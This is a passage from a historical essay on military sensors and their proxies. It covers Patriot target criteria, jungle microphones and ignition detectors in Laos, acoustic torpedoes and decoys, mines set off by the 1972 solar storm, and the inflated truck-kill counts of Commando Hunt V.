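| The crew has a wider picture of the airspace | Would probably have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
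| Planners take the batteries' positions into account | The Tornado might have flown a different route |
| Patriot uses narrower missile criteria | Broad criteria contributed, but no estimate of how likely narrower ones were to exclude the Tornado |

Delaying would have tightened the profile differently, by requiring the object to keep behaving like a missile. The Tornado's path was about to change, while a real missile would presumably have kept coming. But the delay would have used up some of the roughly one minute a crew had to respond to a real missile.

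Whether an automatic protocol is suitable depends on what else is in the sky. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's protocol suited heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could be fatal and a fast-approaching object is probably hostile. It suited Iraq poorly, because nearly everything in the air there was friendly. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have corrected that mismatch, and they would not have protected the F/A-18, which had matched the profile of a ballistic missile.

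## What did sound and magnetic sensors respond to besides their targets?

Designers who used sound or magnetism as a signature had more false alarms to anticipate than those who used radar pulses, because sound and magnetism have many more sources. Fairly few things can produce a radar pulse, since it comes from a manufactured transmitter. Trucks, voices, thunder, bombs and the propellers of ships on every side all make noise, and the Earth's magnetic field changes on its own.

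### Microphones in the jungle

The microphones that the Air Force dropped in Laos had one advantage over its ignition detectors because a person could listen to what they picked up. A technician in Thailand could order a microphone in the trees to send its audio and then judge whether the noise came from a truck, since a listener can usually tell an engine from thunder. Some of the sensors also picked up nearby voices, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force.

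But the technician had to be listening to the right microphone at the right time. Task Force Alpha normally checked its microphones at random, and *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* reports that only 6 percent of these checks found a truck. In the 1971 trial of EDET III, technicians also tried waiting for a nearby ignition detector to respond before they listened, and they heard trucks 50 percent of the time. If both percentages roughly reflect how often a truck was there, a response from EDET III raised the odds of a truck from 6:94 to even, or about sixteenfold. When technicians heard no truck, EDET III may still have detected one, because the two devices fell separately and sometimes landed too far apart to pick up the same truck.

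In the spring of 1970, Task Force Alpha had considerable doubts about the value of acoustic sensors. Three or four good vibration sensors were enough to confirm traffic on a road, and microphones added little except early warning, since they could detect trucks about three times as far away. Microphones seemed almost useless for finding supply dumps. Staff needed photographs and visual reconnaissance to choose where to drop them, and by then they would already know whether the place was worth attacking. The enemy also spread supplies out, so even well-placed microphones in a major storage complex usually picked up little activity.

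In July 1971 Task Force Alpha nevertheless gave the microphones a larger role. Until then, sounds of enemy activity had led to reconnaissance flights, which found the exact place to strike. Under a new scheme called Acoustic Targeting Areas, staff could call in a strike based on sound alone. A person still interpreted the sounds, but staff no longer needed a second kind of evidence, such as the infrared picture that gunship crews wanted before they fired.

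Task Force Alpha's job had shifted from gathering intelligence to developing targets, without any sudden improvement in the microphones. Programmes that might produce reportable bomb damage now had priority over those that counted trucks.

According to the chapter, by July 1971 Task Force Alpha had placed sensors in 27 areas under the scheme, made 40 assessments in 16 of them, and called in two strikes, with unknown results. Two strikes would be far too few to judge the method even if both had hit trucks, because a method that was right only half the time would do that well one time in four.

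The sensors could not show whether a strike had worked. They often responded just after a strike, but the cause could be the bombs, burning fuel or ammunition, or people moving. Task Force Alpha treated heavy continuing activity as a sign of the enemy and a possible reason to strike again, though villagers running from the bombs would have made noise too. It did not record any of these readings as confirmed damage.

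### Torpedoes that steered toward propellers

An acoustic torpedo acted on sound without a person listening to it first. A ship's propeller makes bubbles that collapse noisily, so a moving ship is usually loudest at the stern. In the simplest design, underwater microphones faced slightly left and slightly right, and the rudder kept turning the torpedo toward the louder side until it reached the source.

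The torpedo's target profile was little more than a loud enough noise of roughly the right kind. A submarine captain could aim at a particular ship, but a closer or louder one could draw the torpedo away. The torpedo could also home in on the propellers of the submarine that fired it. Noise from waves could hide a quiet ship or disrupt the torpedo's steering.

Germany built its acoustic Zaunkönig ("wren") torpedo to sink the warships that escorted Allied convoys. U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, a translation of the German U-boat command's war diary, records that crews could use it only against ships moving at medium speeds, and that heavy seas limited its use. The diary gives no reason for either limit. Noise could explain the lower speed limit, because slow ships are quieter, and the limit in heavy seas, because rough water is noisy. But rough water also makes it harder for a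 torpedo to keep its depth.

The torpedo armed soon after launch so that crews could fire it at close range, but this meant it could also hit the U-boat that fired it. After firing, a crew usually had to crash-dive or, if they had fired only from the stern, move away at a certain speed. U-boat command ordered crews to dive and keep silent after launching acoustic torpedoes. The crew of U-862 had to crash-dive when one of their own torpedoes circled back, and U-972 may have been sunk by its own torpedo, though this is unconfirmed.

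The Germans also cut the trials short. According to the diary, normal testing would have lasted until about the beginning of 1944, but the navy's commander-in-chief ordered the torpedo ready for August 1943. An earlier acoustic torpedo, Falke, had an operational trial in February and March 1943. Six boats carried two torpedoes each and fired three in total. One sank a freighter, one hit a freighter "without closer observation", and one failed because of a faulty setting. U-boat command concluded that the trial had "fundamentally proved" the weapon's possibilities.

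### Counting sinkings by ear

U-boats first used the Zaunkönig torpedo in large numbers between 20 and 24 September 1943, against convoy ON 202, which had joined convoy ONS 18 while crossing the Atlantic to America. Afterwards, the U-boat command described the torpedo's use in its diary as "entirely successful". familyheritage.ca's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* gives the actual losses.

| | U-boat command's claim | Actual losses |
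|---|---|---|
| Escorts | 12 sunk, 3 more probably sunk | 3 sunk, plus HMS *Lagan*, which reached port but was a total loss |
| Merchant ships | 9 sunk, 2 more torpedoed | 6 sunk |

The German figures were more than propaganda, because they also appear in the diary, a military record. Greymouth Evening Star's *Convoy and U-boats* (1943) reports that Berlin publicly announced the same twelve escorts and nine ships. An Allied statement that October, in Ashburton Guardian's *Sinkings by U-boats* (1943), also reported the loss of three escorts.

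The Germans overestimated the number of merchant ships they had sunk by half, and the number of escorts by a factor of three or four. They credited the Zaunkönig with all twelve escorts they claimed, but with only one merchant ship. The numbers are small, and fog and darkness made everything harder to see, but the larger error involved the weapon that usually forced its users to dive.

A crew that had dived could not watch the target, so, like the torpedo, it relied largely on sound, listening for an explosion to judge the result. An explosion was weak evidence of a sinking because there were many other sources of explosions. U-boat Archive's *U-305* (2023), a translated log of one of the boats in the battle, records distant detonations on every day from 25 to 29 August, weeks before its first listed attack. On the 29th the crew heard between six and ten at ten-minute intervals. During a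 convoy battle there were also depth charges and other boats' torpedoes. U-boat command expected a small share of Zaunkönigs to explode by themselves, because their fuzes were designed to work without touching a ship. Any of these explosions could sound like a hit if it came at about the right time.

The diary lists 24 firings and 16 hits, three of them only probable. Fifteen of the claimed hits were on escorts. Even if Zaunkönigs were responsible for all four escorts lost, eleven claims remain to be explained. Some may have been hits on ships that survived or second hits on the same ship, and two crews may have claimed the same ship. The rest were presumably misses followed by an explosion. Four escorts for 24 firings is a success rate of about 17 percent, whereas the diary gives 54 percent, counting only the 13 hits recorded as certain.

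On 22 September, U-boat command believed that its boats had already sunk ten escorts, yet the boats still reported a very strong screen around the convoy. The command assumed that the enemy had sent reinforcements. This was a reasonable guess, and the second convoy had brought its own escorts. But the command's diary doesn't mention the simpler explanation that most of the "sunk" ships were still afloat. The command then planned for every boat based in western France to carry the torpedo. According to familyheritage.ca, Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, thought the results showed that attacks on convoys were feasible again. But Allied crews would soon be towing noise-making decoys.

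### How a ship disturbs a magnetic field

A ship's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field around it, so the field at a magnetic mine on the seabed changes as the ship passes overhead. A sensor in the mine registers the change, and the mine explodes if the change matches the mine's profile.

A magnetic sensor measures the total field at one point, which is the Earth's field plus whatever a nearby ship adds, so a change in either can look the same in its reading. The Earth's field drifts a little every day, but a designer can screen out that drift by making the weapon respond only to faster changes.

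The screening can fail during a solar storm. The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, and if a fast one hits the Earth's magnetic field, it compresses the field abruptly. Instruments on the ground record a sudden jump, even though nothing has moved past them.

### The explosions off Hon La

In May 1972 American aircraft began dropping mines, many with magnetic sensors, into the waters off North Vietnam's ports. The Conversation's *Blasts from the past* gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 4 August the crew of a Navy aircraft near a minefield off Hon La saw 20 to 25 explosions in about 30 seconds. They also saw 25 to 30 patches of mud in the water nearby, which may have marked earlier explosions.

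The mines could self-destruct after a set time, but the earliest were not due to do so for another 30 days. On 15 August Admiral Bernard Clarey, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, asked whether the Sun might be responsible. Investigators visited government space scientists near Boulder, Colorado, and the Navy concluded that there was "a high degree of probability" that the solar storm had set off the mines.

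The incident stayed obscure for decades but was not entirely secret. Greer (1997) mentions in passing in *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor* that an electromagnetic anomaly "from a sunspot" detonated a large number of mines, which the Navy then replaced. In 2018 Delores Knipp, a space-weather researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, and her colleagues brought the incident to other scientists' attention. According to CU Boulder's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018), Knipp started with a colleague's memory of naval officers visiting his boss, then found a Navy report declassified around 1990.

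### How good is the evidence for the Sun?

The timing of the mine explosions fits the solar storm well. *Review of the August 1972 and March 1989 Space Weather Events* (Tsurutani, Sen and colleagues, 2024) describes a cloud of solar gas that reached the Earth in about 14.6 hours, the fastest crossing on record. It arrived at 20:54 universal time on 4 August. At 22:40 a long-distance telephone cable in the American Midwest failed. Trouble on North American power systems began about two minutes later, when it was about a quarter to six in the morning in North Vietnam. *August 4, 1972* (Knipp, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) links the mine explosions to the sudden magnetic impulses that disturbed the American grid at dusk, and places them at dawn in Vietnam.

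In local time, however, that was 5 August. The match works only if "4 August" is in universal time, because dawn on the 4th in Vietnam came before the storm's first shock reached the Earth.

The burst of explosions also points to a shared cause, since two dozen unrelated faults are unlikely to occur within half a minute. A mine that set off its neighbours could also produce a burst, but only within one minefield. *Powerful solar storm likely detonated mines during Vietnam War* (Griffin, 2018) reports Knipp's account that the Navy attributed more than 4,000 detonations to the storm. A local chain reaction could not explain that many. But the figure of 4,000 is less certain than the sighting, because the aircraft's crew saw a few dozen explosions at most, and Knipp and colleagues put the total at "dozens (and probably thousands)".

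The August 1972 storm looked ordinary on the standard scale, the Dst index. This index measures how far a magnetic storm depresses the Earth's field, in nanoteslas, and a more negative value means a stronger storm. The Conversation gives −125 for August 1972 and −222 for a storm in 2015. Tsurutani and colleagues estimate about −1,760 for the great storm of 1859.

The index was a poor proxy for the danger to mines, which it was not designed to measure. Scientists use it to estimate the total energy of charged particles circling the Earth. It averages readings from four stations near the equator over an hour, which hides short jumps. If the field rose by 60 nanoteslas for one minute and then returned to normal, the average for that hour would change by only 1 nanotesla. A mine that responds to rapid change could therefore explode during a storm that barely registers on the index.

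The evidence is weakest on how much the magnetic field changed at the minefield itself. Researchers estimated a change of about 700 nanoteslas per minute for the failed cable in the Midwest. But a later analysis described by Tsurutani and colleagues traced that change to a localised electric current in the upper atmosphere, so the figure is of little use for estimating the change off Vietnam. Griffin reports only Knipp's judgement that the changes there were "likely" strong enough to set off the mines. The evidence that the Sun was responsible is therefore circumstantial, but much stronger than the evidence for any other cause the Navy considered.

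### Why ordinary tests would have missed it

Scientists in 1972 knew that solar activity disturbed the Earth's magnetic field, but the Navy apparently had not planned for a disturbance that could set off its mines. Griffin quotes a report, apparently the Navy's history of the campaign, *The Mining of North Vietnam, 8 May 1972 to 14 January 1973* (U.S. Navy, 1975), that calls this the first example of what "the vagaries of nature" could do to a major mining campaign.

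Testers would not have found the problem by sailing ships past a mine or leaving it on the seabed for a few weeks without a solar storm. If a storm strong enough to set off the mines came once every twenty years on average, a year-long trial would have about a 5 percent chance of including one. Testing a thousand mines instead of ten would not improve the odds, because the same solar weather would affect them all.

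If each of 1,000 mines independently has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, about ten go off every year and people notice the problem. If the only cause is a storm that sets off every mine at once, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 explode in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99. Someone with records from only a few years without such a storm would conclude that the mines had no false alarms.

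Scientific American's *A Solar Storm Detonated U.S. Navy Mines During the Vietnam War* reports that the 1972 storm also switched on Air Force sensors, which falsely indicated a nuclear explosion. A second sensor helps little when one cause triggers both, as with a lorry that is hot and loud.

Anticipating a hazard helps, even if the details turn out to be wrong. In 1966 the planners of the Laos sensor network knew an enemy could jam the radio link between the sensors and the aircraft overhead. They accepted the risk because protecting the link would have slowed the programme. According to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, the North Vietnamese never jammed it, but severe interference appeared anyway in 1970 and 1971. Investigators examined 29 cases and found that they coincided closely with jamming by American B-52 bombers and their escorts.

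Almost all detonations in the minefields off North Vietnam had to be false alarms, because ships avoided the mines. Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* records that 27 merchant ships stayed in Haiphong for the rest of 1972 rather than risk the mined waters, and Greer writes that no ships challenged the minefield there. The minefield closed the port because captains believed it was dangerous, and the false detonations did not change that.

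## How did opponents exploit the gap between signature and target?

Lightning and the Sun set off sensors by accident, but an opponent who knows or guesses what a sensor responds to can cause errors on purpose. The opponent can suppress the signature to cause a miss or imitate it to cause a false alarm. The opponent can also leave the signature unchanged and operate at a place or time where nobody is measuring it, in which case even a perfect sensor would not help.

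### Going quiet

The simplest defence against an acoustic torpedo was to slow down. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy analysis written soon after the German surrender, slowing from 15 knots to 7 cut the distance at which the torpedo could home on a ship to about a fifth. But a slow ship is an easier target for ordinary torpedoes, which do not home on sound, so slowing down helped only against the acoustic kind.

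A radar crew faces a harder version of this choice, because switching off the radar to escape an anti-radiation missile also leaves the crew unable to detect aircraft. As long as fear of the missile keeps the crew from using the radar, the attacker gains much of what a hit would have achieved.

People on foot could easily go quiet by stopping for a while. U.S. Army Vietnam's *Combat Intelligence Lessons* (1971) includes a report that units of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, stopped all activity when they saw an aircraft and counted any sensors it dropped. A small group then searched for the sensors. If it found fewer than the unit had counted, everyone left the area until someone had found the rest. The Army graded this report C-6; the 6 means that analysts could not judge whether it was true. A captured circular from December 1970 supports part of it. The circular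 told units to watch for falling objects, find them and take out the batteries. It said that nobody knew how the devices worked, but units didn't need to know that to remove a battery.

The North Vietnamese hid whole roads on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Nalty writes that by January 1973 trucks could drive the length of the trail under a canopy thickened with vines, fresh branches and even potted plants, coming out only to cross streams. The canopy hid the trucks from eyes and cameras, but suppressing one signature usually leaves the others. Their engines still shook the ground, and their ignition systems still gave off radio noise.

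### A louder target behind the ship

By the end of 1943, Allied escorts could tow noisemakers to draw acoustic torpedoes away. The usual type was a pair of metal bars or pipes that knocked together when towed, making more noise than the ship. Navies already used such devices to set off acoustic mines.

The British and the Americans disagreed about how many noisemakers a ship should tow, because they did not know from which directions the torpedo detected sound. If it detected sound mainly from in front, it might pass over a single noisemaker, lose it, and then detect the ship ahead. British planners expected this and chose to tow two, side by side. The Americans thought one was probably enough, partly because prisoners had told them, wrongly, that the torpedo's microphones were along its sides. A pair was also hard to make and handle.

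In June 1944 American ships captured a U-boat with two of the torpedoes aboard. Laboratory measurements showed that the torpedoes did listen mainly forward, so a single noisemaker might sometimes fail. But when the Navy ran captured torpedoes at sea that October, single noisemakers gave good protection. The torpedoes swung so widely from side to side as they approached that they never passed directly over the noisemaker.

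Engineers explained the swinging only after the war. The torpedo's steering circuits responded differently to the clatter of the pipes than to the steadier noise of a ship. Close to the noisemaker, they stopped correcting the course until the torpedo had turned well away. The decoy worked better than expected partly because its noise differed from a ship's.

The Americans had also considered firing machine guns into the water or setting off strings of small explosive charges. These would have sounded loud to a person, but analysts expected the torpedo's circuits to respond weakly to short, separate bangs. A decoy has to match the target profile, which people can't reliably judge by ear.

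Towing a noisemaker made an escort less manoeuvrable, interfered with its own sonar and gave the U-boat early warning that it was coming. It is difficult to tell from Allied records whether the protection was worth these drawbacks. By the end of the war in Europe, the Navy had counted 51 probable hits by acoustic torpedoes, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships. Only 7 of those 32 ships were towing a noisemaker.

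Whether that is encouraging depends on how many of the ships under attack were towing a noisemaker. If half were, they took 7 hits and the other half took 25, so noisemakers cut the risk by about 72 percent. If only a fifth were, ships with noisemakers were hit slightly more often than the rest. The Navy had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed, so *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* looks to captured German files for a better answer. It also mentions a report that U-boat crews had orders not to fire acoustic torpedoes near a noisemaker unless their boat was almost directly behind the ship. If crews obeyed, noisemakers prevented some attacks without having to divert a torpedo.

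### Did buckets of urine fool the "people sniffer"?

In Vietnam the US Army used a device called the people sniffer, which was supposed to detect human sweat. It was adapted from a Navy instrument that found submarines by counting particles of diesel exhaust in the air. Sweat contains ammonia, which forms particles when it meets hydrochloric acid, so General Electric added the acid to the instrument, expecting it to detect people. Soldiers first carried it on their backs, but it tended to detect them. The Army then mounted a version on helicopters.

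Reid Kirby's 2007 article in Army Chemical Review reports that enemy troops hung up buckets of mud and urine and lit fires to confuse the device's readings. This is an example of imitation, but the evidence that the urine worked is poor, because the device apparently could not detect ammonia reliably.

In 1967 the Army's scientific advisers sent John Baldeschwieler, a Stanford chemist, to check the device. In *John D. Baldeschwieler*, an oral history recorded in 2001, he recalls flights over Vietnam on which a chemical officer watched the device's needle and called out targets. Baldeschwieler suspected the officer was reacting to other clues but could not be sure, so he recommended a controlled experiment. A month or two later, in the Florida Everglades, his team released measured amounts of ammonia from a tank, and the method failed. He describes the needle's movements as random and the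 ammonia idea as "completely fallacious".

The developers had earlier obtained a much better result in Panama. A soldier walked down a trail toward a mock ambush and dropped a card wherever the device seemed to give a signal. After many walks, the cards clustered around the ambush. But Baldeschwieler found that the soldier had walked the full distance only on the first run and had turned back sooner as the day got hotter, so the positions of the cards reflected how far he chose to walk.

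The device could still find people, though not in the way its designers intended. It counted particles of any kind, so in clean air it picked up smoke from cooking stoves and particles from electric generators. Fires would therefore have made good decoys, but urine probably would not have worked. Soldiers may well have hung up the buckets anyway, since they could have believed the same explanation of the device as the Americans did. If a helicopter crew then reported people near a bucket, the cause could have been chance or smoke from an abandoned camp, which could linger for hours.

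The Americans also used imitation. Enemy troops often held their fire when they recognised a sniffer mission, but they tried to shoot down aircraft spraying herbicide. Michie and Botwinick (1971), in *Vietnam After-Action Conference Held 12-13 January 1971*, report that spraying aircraft sometimes flew in the sniffer formation to draw less fire. At other times a crew fitted a helicopter with two pipes that looked like spraying equipment, so that enemy troops would shoot at it and reveal their positions to the gunships. Enemy troops also relied on a proxy, the look of an aircraft or its formation, to decide what to shoot at.

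### Chains, recordings and staged explosions

A false alarm wastes some of a gunship crew's time, but it destroys a mine. Alton Slay, a senior officer at Seventh Air Force, thought magnetic mines on the trail had some value only if aircraft dropped them together with other mines or delayed-action bombs. Otherwise, Nalty explains, the North Vietnamese could explode them harmlessly with chains or other metal.

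Slay had a much higher opinion of a mine with long triggers that spread across the ground. The North Vietnamese general Dinh Duc Thieu disagreed, saying troops could easily clear these mines by throwing rocks or dragging branches over the triggers. Neither opinion is evidence of how long the clearing took, which might have mattered more to a convoy than whether the mines eventually exploded.

The North Vietnamese may never have played recordings of trucks to fool the trail's microphones, although this is the best-known trick for deceiving them. Thieu said the North Vietnamese could recognise aircraft dropping sensors because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the objects fell more slowly. Nalty adds that troops who knew roughly where the sensors were could find and wreck them, avoid them or fool them, "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises", but he gives no case of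 anyone playing such a recording.

Fooling the sensors with recorded truck noise would also have been difficult. A good recording might convince a technician listening in Thailand, but it would not shake the ground like a truck, so nearby vibration sensors would probably not detect anything. To imitate traffic passing a string of sensors, someone would have had to carry the loudspeaker down the road at the speed of a truck.

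There is better evidence that the North Vietnamese faked the signs of a successful attack. A North Vietnamese company commander who changed sides in Laos told interrogators that his forces built dummy positions at least 500 metres from the real ones and set off explosives in them during air strikes. An American pilot who saw a second explosion after his bombs went off would naturally think he had hit fuel or ammunition, which would encourage the Americans to bomb the wrong place again. U.S. Army Vietnam passed the commander's account on as a warning. The evidence rests on his account alone, but the trick takes few resources and no knowledge of the sensors.

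The same officer described a trick for making a force seem larger. A company asked a village for a guide, let the guide go home after the march, then returned and asked for another guide to the same place. After several rounds, it looked to the villagers as if several companies had passed. Anyone who later estimated troop numbers by questioning the villagers would have heard consistent accounts and counted too many troops.

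### Other roads, other hours

Every dry season the Air Force bombed much the same narrow points on the trail, but trucks kept getting through because the North Vietnamese quickly repaired the road or drove around the damage. William Skliar, who ran Seventh Air Force's control centre during one of the campaigns, called the repeated bombing "static tactics" because it let the North Vietnamese place repair crews and anti-aircraft guns in advance.

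New roads were an even bigger problem, because the Air Force could place sensors only along routes it already knew. A truck on an unknown road could go undetected however much noise it made. Nalty estimates that the road network may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails, and each dry season the Americans discovered parts of it that they had not suspected.

Avoidance is also easy to mistake for successful bombing. If half the trucks on a watched road move to an unwatched one, the sensors detect half as much traffic, just as they would if bombing had destroyed half the trucks. Only someone who checked other roads or counted the supplies arriving in the south could tell the difference.

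The drivers also avoided certain hours. Fighter-bombers on daytime patrol usually returned to base late in the afternoon, partly to suit the ground crews, who changed shifts then. The gunships came later, because twilight blinded their infrared sensors and made the black aircraft easy to see from the ground. For a few hours in between, neither kind of patrol covered the trail properly. Because this timetable was predictable, the North Vietnamese could run convoys through the gap with little risk and without hiding the trucks, especially in the last dry-season campaign.

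### Changes with other causes

A change can defeat a sensor even if no one made it for that purpose. In the rainy months, much of the trail's cargo went by water, where sensors along the roads would have missed it. Ignition detectors also missed the growing number of diesel vehicles, such as tanks and bulldozers, which are useful for reasons unrelated to their radio noise.

The sensor's readings alone may not be enough to tell whether a change was deliberate. A deliberate change should appear after the opponent learns of the sensor and be strongest where the sensor is in use. The Americans reported more diesels in mid-1971, when the ground-based ignition detector had only just finished its trial, so that detector is unlikely to have been the reason. Gunships had carried a similar detector for longer, so deception is a little harder to rule out.

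The enemy's reason for using diesels matters most when someone tries to fix the sensor. A new sensor that detects diesels will probably keep working if the enemy uses them because it needs heavy vehicles, but if the enemy chose them to escape detection, it will look for a way around the new sensor too. For this reason, AI researchers separate such "adversarial" cases from other cases of Goodhart's law, which describes how measures fail once people rely on them.

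### How decoys defeat an accurate sensor

If an opponent sets out *n* decoys for each real target and a weapon's sensor cannot tell decoys from targets, an object the weapon selects at random has a 1 / (1 + *n*) chance of being a real target. That chance is a half with one decoy per target and a tenth with nine.

The sensor's precision in trials, the share of its alarms that were right, makes no difference to this result if the trials included no decoys. In the earlier example based on the ignition detector's trial, 80 of 88 alarms were right and lightning caused the other 8, a precision of 91 percent. Nine perfect decoys for each truck would add 720 false alarms and reduce precision to 9.9 percent. Eliminating every lightning alarm would then raise it only to 10 percent.

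Decoys are seldom perfect. Let *r* be the chance that the weapon selects a particular decoy, divided by the chance that it selects a particular real target. With *n* decoys for each real target, the chance that a selected object is real is 1 / (1 + *nr*). The right-hand column below could describe a second sensor that accepts every real target but only one decoy in ten.

| Decoys per real target | Perfect decoys (*r* = 1) | Decoys selected a tenth as often (*r* = 0.1) |
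|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 77% |
| 9 | 10% | 53% |

A decoy can also attract a weapon more strongly than the target does. A torpedo that steers toward the louder source will usually head for a noisemaker instead of the ship, so *r* is greater than 1. If the torpedo is nine times as likely to steer toward the noisemaker as toward the ship, one noisemaker protects the ship as well as nine perfect copies would.

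Cost limits how large *n* can be. An attacker who cannot tell the objects apart needs on average 1 + *n* strikes for each real target hit, so each extra decoy per target adds one strike. Decoys are therefore worth using while they cost less than the weapons wasted on them. A fire in the jungle costs almost nothing. The US Navy considered throwing disposable noisemakers from its ships, but a crew would have had to launch at least one every 90 seconds while a torpedo attack was possible, which was practical only when they knew a submarine was close.

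When a weapon uses more sensors, its opponent has to imitate more features at once. *The Shadowy World Of Submarine And Ship-Launched Torpedo Countermeasures*, an article on the defence news site The War Zone, explains that devices that only mask a submarine's noise are ineffective against most modern torpedoes, which have other ways of searching, so some newer decoys combine masking noise with jamming and false echoes.

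Decoys on land have developed in the same direction. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals* describes an American unit that set up inflatable guns with transmitters that sent false radio signals. An opponent who checked the signals against a picture would have found that they matched. The unit wanted opponents to attack the decoys because firing at them would reveal the attackers' positions.

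## How was the gap discovered, and why did it take so long?

Missed diesel trucks, unwatched roads and staged explosions should all have affected the results of the campaign on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The Air Force measured those results mainly by counting the trucks its crews reported destroyed. That count was itself a proxy for the amount of supplies kept from reaching South Vietnam, and it made the sensors' faults harder to notice.

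The count peaked in Commando Hunt V, the dry-season campaign from 10 October 1970 to 30 April 1971. Crews reported 16,226 trucks destroyed and 4,700 damaged, or 20,926 in all, about twice the figure for the previous dry season. AC-130 crews claimed 12,741 of them.

The most detailed account of what was wrong with these numbers is the Air Force's own audit, *USAF Operations in Laos* (Clay, 1972), which compared the claims with photographs, sensor counts and a firing test. The study bears the name of General Lucius Clay, and the claims it examined were made under his command of Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign. According to its disclaimer, the study was meant to identify problems and made little effort to balance them with achievements.

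### Why a kill count could not reveal a miss

A truck entered the count only if a crew found it, attacked it and reported a result, so trucks that no sensor detected were left out. False alarms usually were too, because a crew that found an empty road had nothing to claim. The count depended on how much traffic and how many gunships there were, how accurate the guns were and how generously results were scored. It could rise even if the sensors were missing a growing share of the trucks.

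Suppose 1,000 trucks use the trail in one season, the sensors detect 500 of them, and crews destroy 100. The next season 3,000 trucks use it, many of them on new roads. The sensors detect 750, and crews with better guns destroy 200. The kill count has doubled, but the share of trucks detected has fallen from half to a quarter, and the number getting through has risen from 900 to 2,800.

The number of fires and explosions that crews reported should have caused concern. Trucks carrying fuel or ammunition often burn or explode when shells hit them, so destroying twice as many trucks should have caused more fires and explosions. But crews reported about 16,300 in attacks on trucks during Commando Hunt V, down from about 22,000 in the previous dry season. The number per claimed truck fell from 2.2 to 0.8. Clay calls the fall curious but doesn't pursue it.

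CIA analysts had described a similar divergence several months earlier. In October 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked the agency how much the bombing and ground raids in southern Laos had destroyed. The analysts answered that reported truck losses in the 1970 wet season were about 25 percent higher than a year before, while fires and explosions were 25 percent lower (CIA, 1970). The trucks might have been carrying less flammable cargo. But two measures that would normally rise together had diverged in two successive seasons, and the Air Force's own tables were enough to show it.

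### What counted as a destroyed truck

The scoring rule was part of the explanation. During Commando Hunt V, an AC-130 crew that hit a truck directly with its larger cannon reported the truck as destroyed, even if nothing burned or exploded. If the shell landed just short, the crew reported the truck as damaged. Clay found that no higher headquarters had ordered this rule, and called its appearance in late 1970 inexplicable.

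The rule had some basis. The gunships had a new incendiary shell, and experience suggested that its fragments did considerable damage even when it missed by several metres. But nobody checked the rule against the condition of a truck after an attack until near the end of the campaign, when AC-130s fired at standard American trucks at Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam. Near misses did little except flatten tyres. Direct hits that started no fire did not destroy a truck, and some caused only damage that a mechanic could easily repair.

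Seventh Air Force then told gunship crews that a truck had to explode or burn before they could report it destroyed. It left the campaign's official total unchanged but estimated what the AC-130 figures would have been under the new rule. The figures for all aircraft use that estimate in place of the original AC-130 figures.

| | Reported at the time | Under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| AC-130s, destroyed | 10,112 | 4,595 |
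| AC-130s, damaged | 2,629 | 6,137 |
| All aircraft, destroyed | 16,226 | about 10,700 |
| All aircraft, damaged | 4,700 | about 8,200 |
| All aircraft, combined | 20,926 | about 18,900 |

The number of trucks counted as destroyed fell by a third, and the AC-130s' share of it fell by more than half. But the combined total of destroyed and damaged trucks fell by only about 2,000, or 1,500 by another count, because most of the trucks no longer counted as destroyed were relabeled "damaged". Anyone who looked only at the combined total would have thought the correction trivial.

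The rule also affected comparisons between aircraft. AC-130 gunships had claimed 7.7 destroyed trucks per attack mission, against about 2.2 for the B-57G, a light bomber converted for night attacks. Under the stricter rule, the AC-130 figure drops to 3.5. That is still higher than the B-57G's, but the much smaller gap would matter to an officer deciding which aircraft to buy.

Even the stricter rule was an approximation. At Bien Hoa, a sustained fire did not always make a truck a total loss, and the North Vietnamese could salvage parts from a wreck. Clay concludes that the North Vietnamese had not necessarily lost a truck reported as "destroyed", even if the crew had followed the rule carefully.

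Some trucks counted as "destroyed" were probably back on the road. The distinction between "destroyed" and "damaged" caused the opposite error in a count of American helicopter losses. The US Army supplied the helicopters for Lam Son 719, a South Vietnamese invasion of Laos in early 1971, and roughly a fifth of those it reported as damaged turned out never to fly again. Seventh Air Force intelligence had counted 114 helicopters lost, but Clay gives an estimate of well over 200.

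### Looking for the wrecks

Photographing the wrecks was the obvious way to check the claims. Between December 1969 and June 1970, a reconnaissance wing received requests to check 4,747 claimed truck kills. Good photographs covered most of the sites, but the wing confirmed only 171 kills, or 3.6 percent.

That percentage is a minimum, because crews sometimes reported the wrong coordinates, the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks under the trees, and some trucks were already under the trees when they were hit. The wing's commander knew all this and still thought the confirmed share should have been much higher. Similar attempts in the following dry season were no more successful.

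AC-130 crews also videotaped their attacks. Analysts could verify no more than half the reported hits from the tapes, partly because fires and exploding shells blinded the cameras. The recording was therefore most likely to fail when an attack did the most damage, so some of the unverified hits were probably genuine. But the verified hits may overstate the number of trucks destroyed, because a truck could survive a hit.

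Claims held up better when someone could inspect the result closely. Crews reported destroying 74 tanks during the main part of Lam Son 719, and ground teams or airborne controllers confirmed 61 of them. The controllers were airmen too, so the confirmation was not fully independent, and a wrecked tank is harder to hide than a wrecked truck. Aircrews also sometimes underclaimed. They reported killing 2,504 enemy soldiers in the operation, while South Vietnamese troops put the number killed from the air at 4,364. The higher figure was also disputed, but it suggests that the truck count had problems of its own, beyond any general habit of exaggeration.

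### Counting the trucks that were left

If crews destroyed thousands of trucks, the North Vietnamese must have had fewer left or imported more. The number lost equals the number they started with, plus imports, minus the number left. An analyst can therefore use these figures to test the crews' claims without finding any wrecks.

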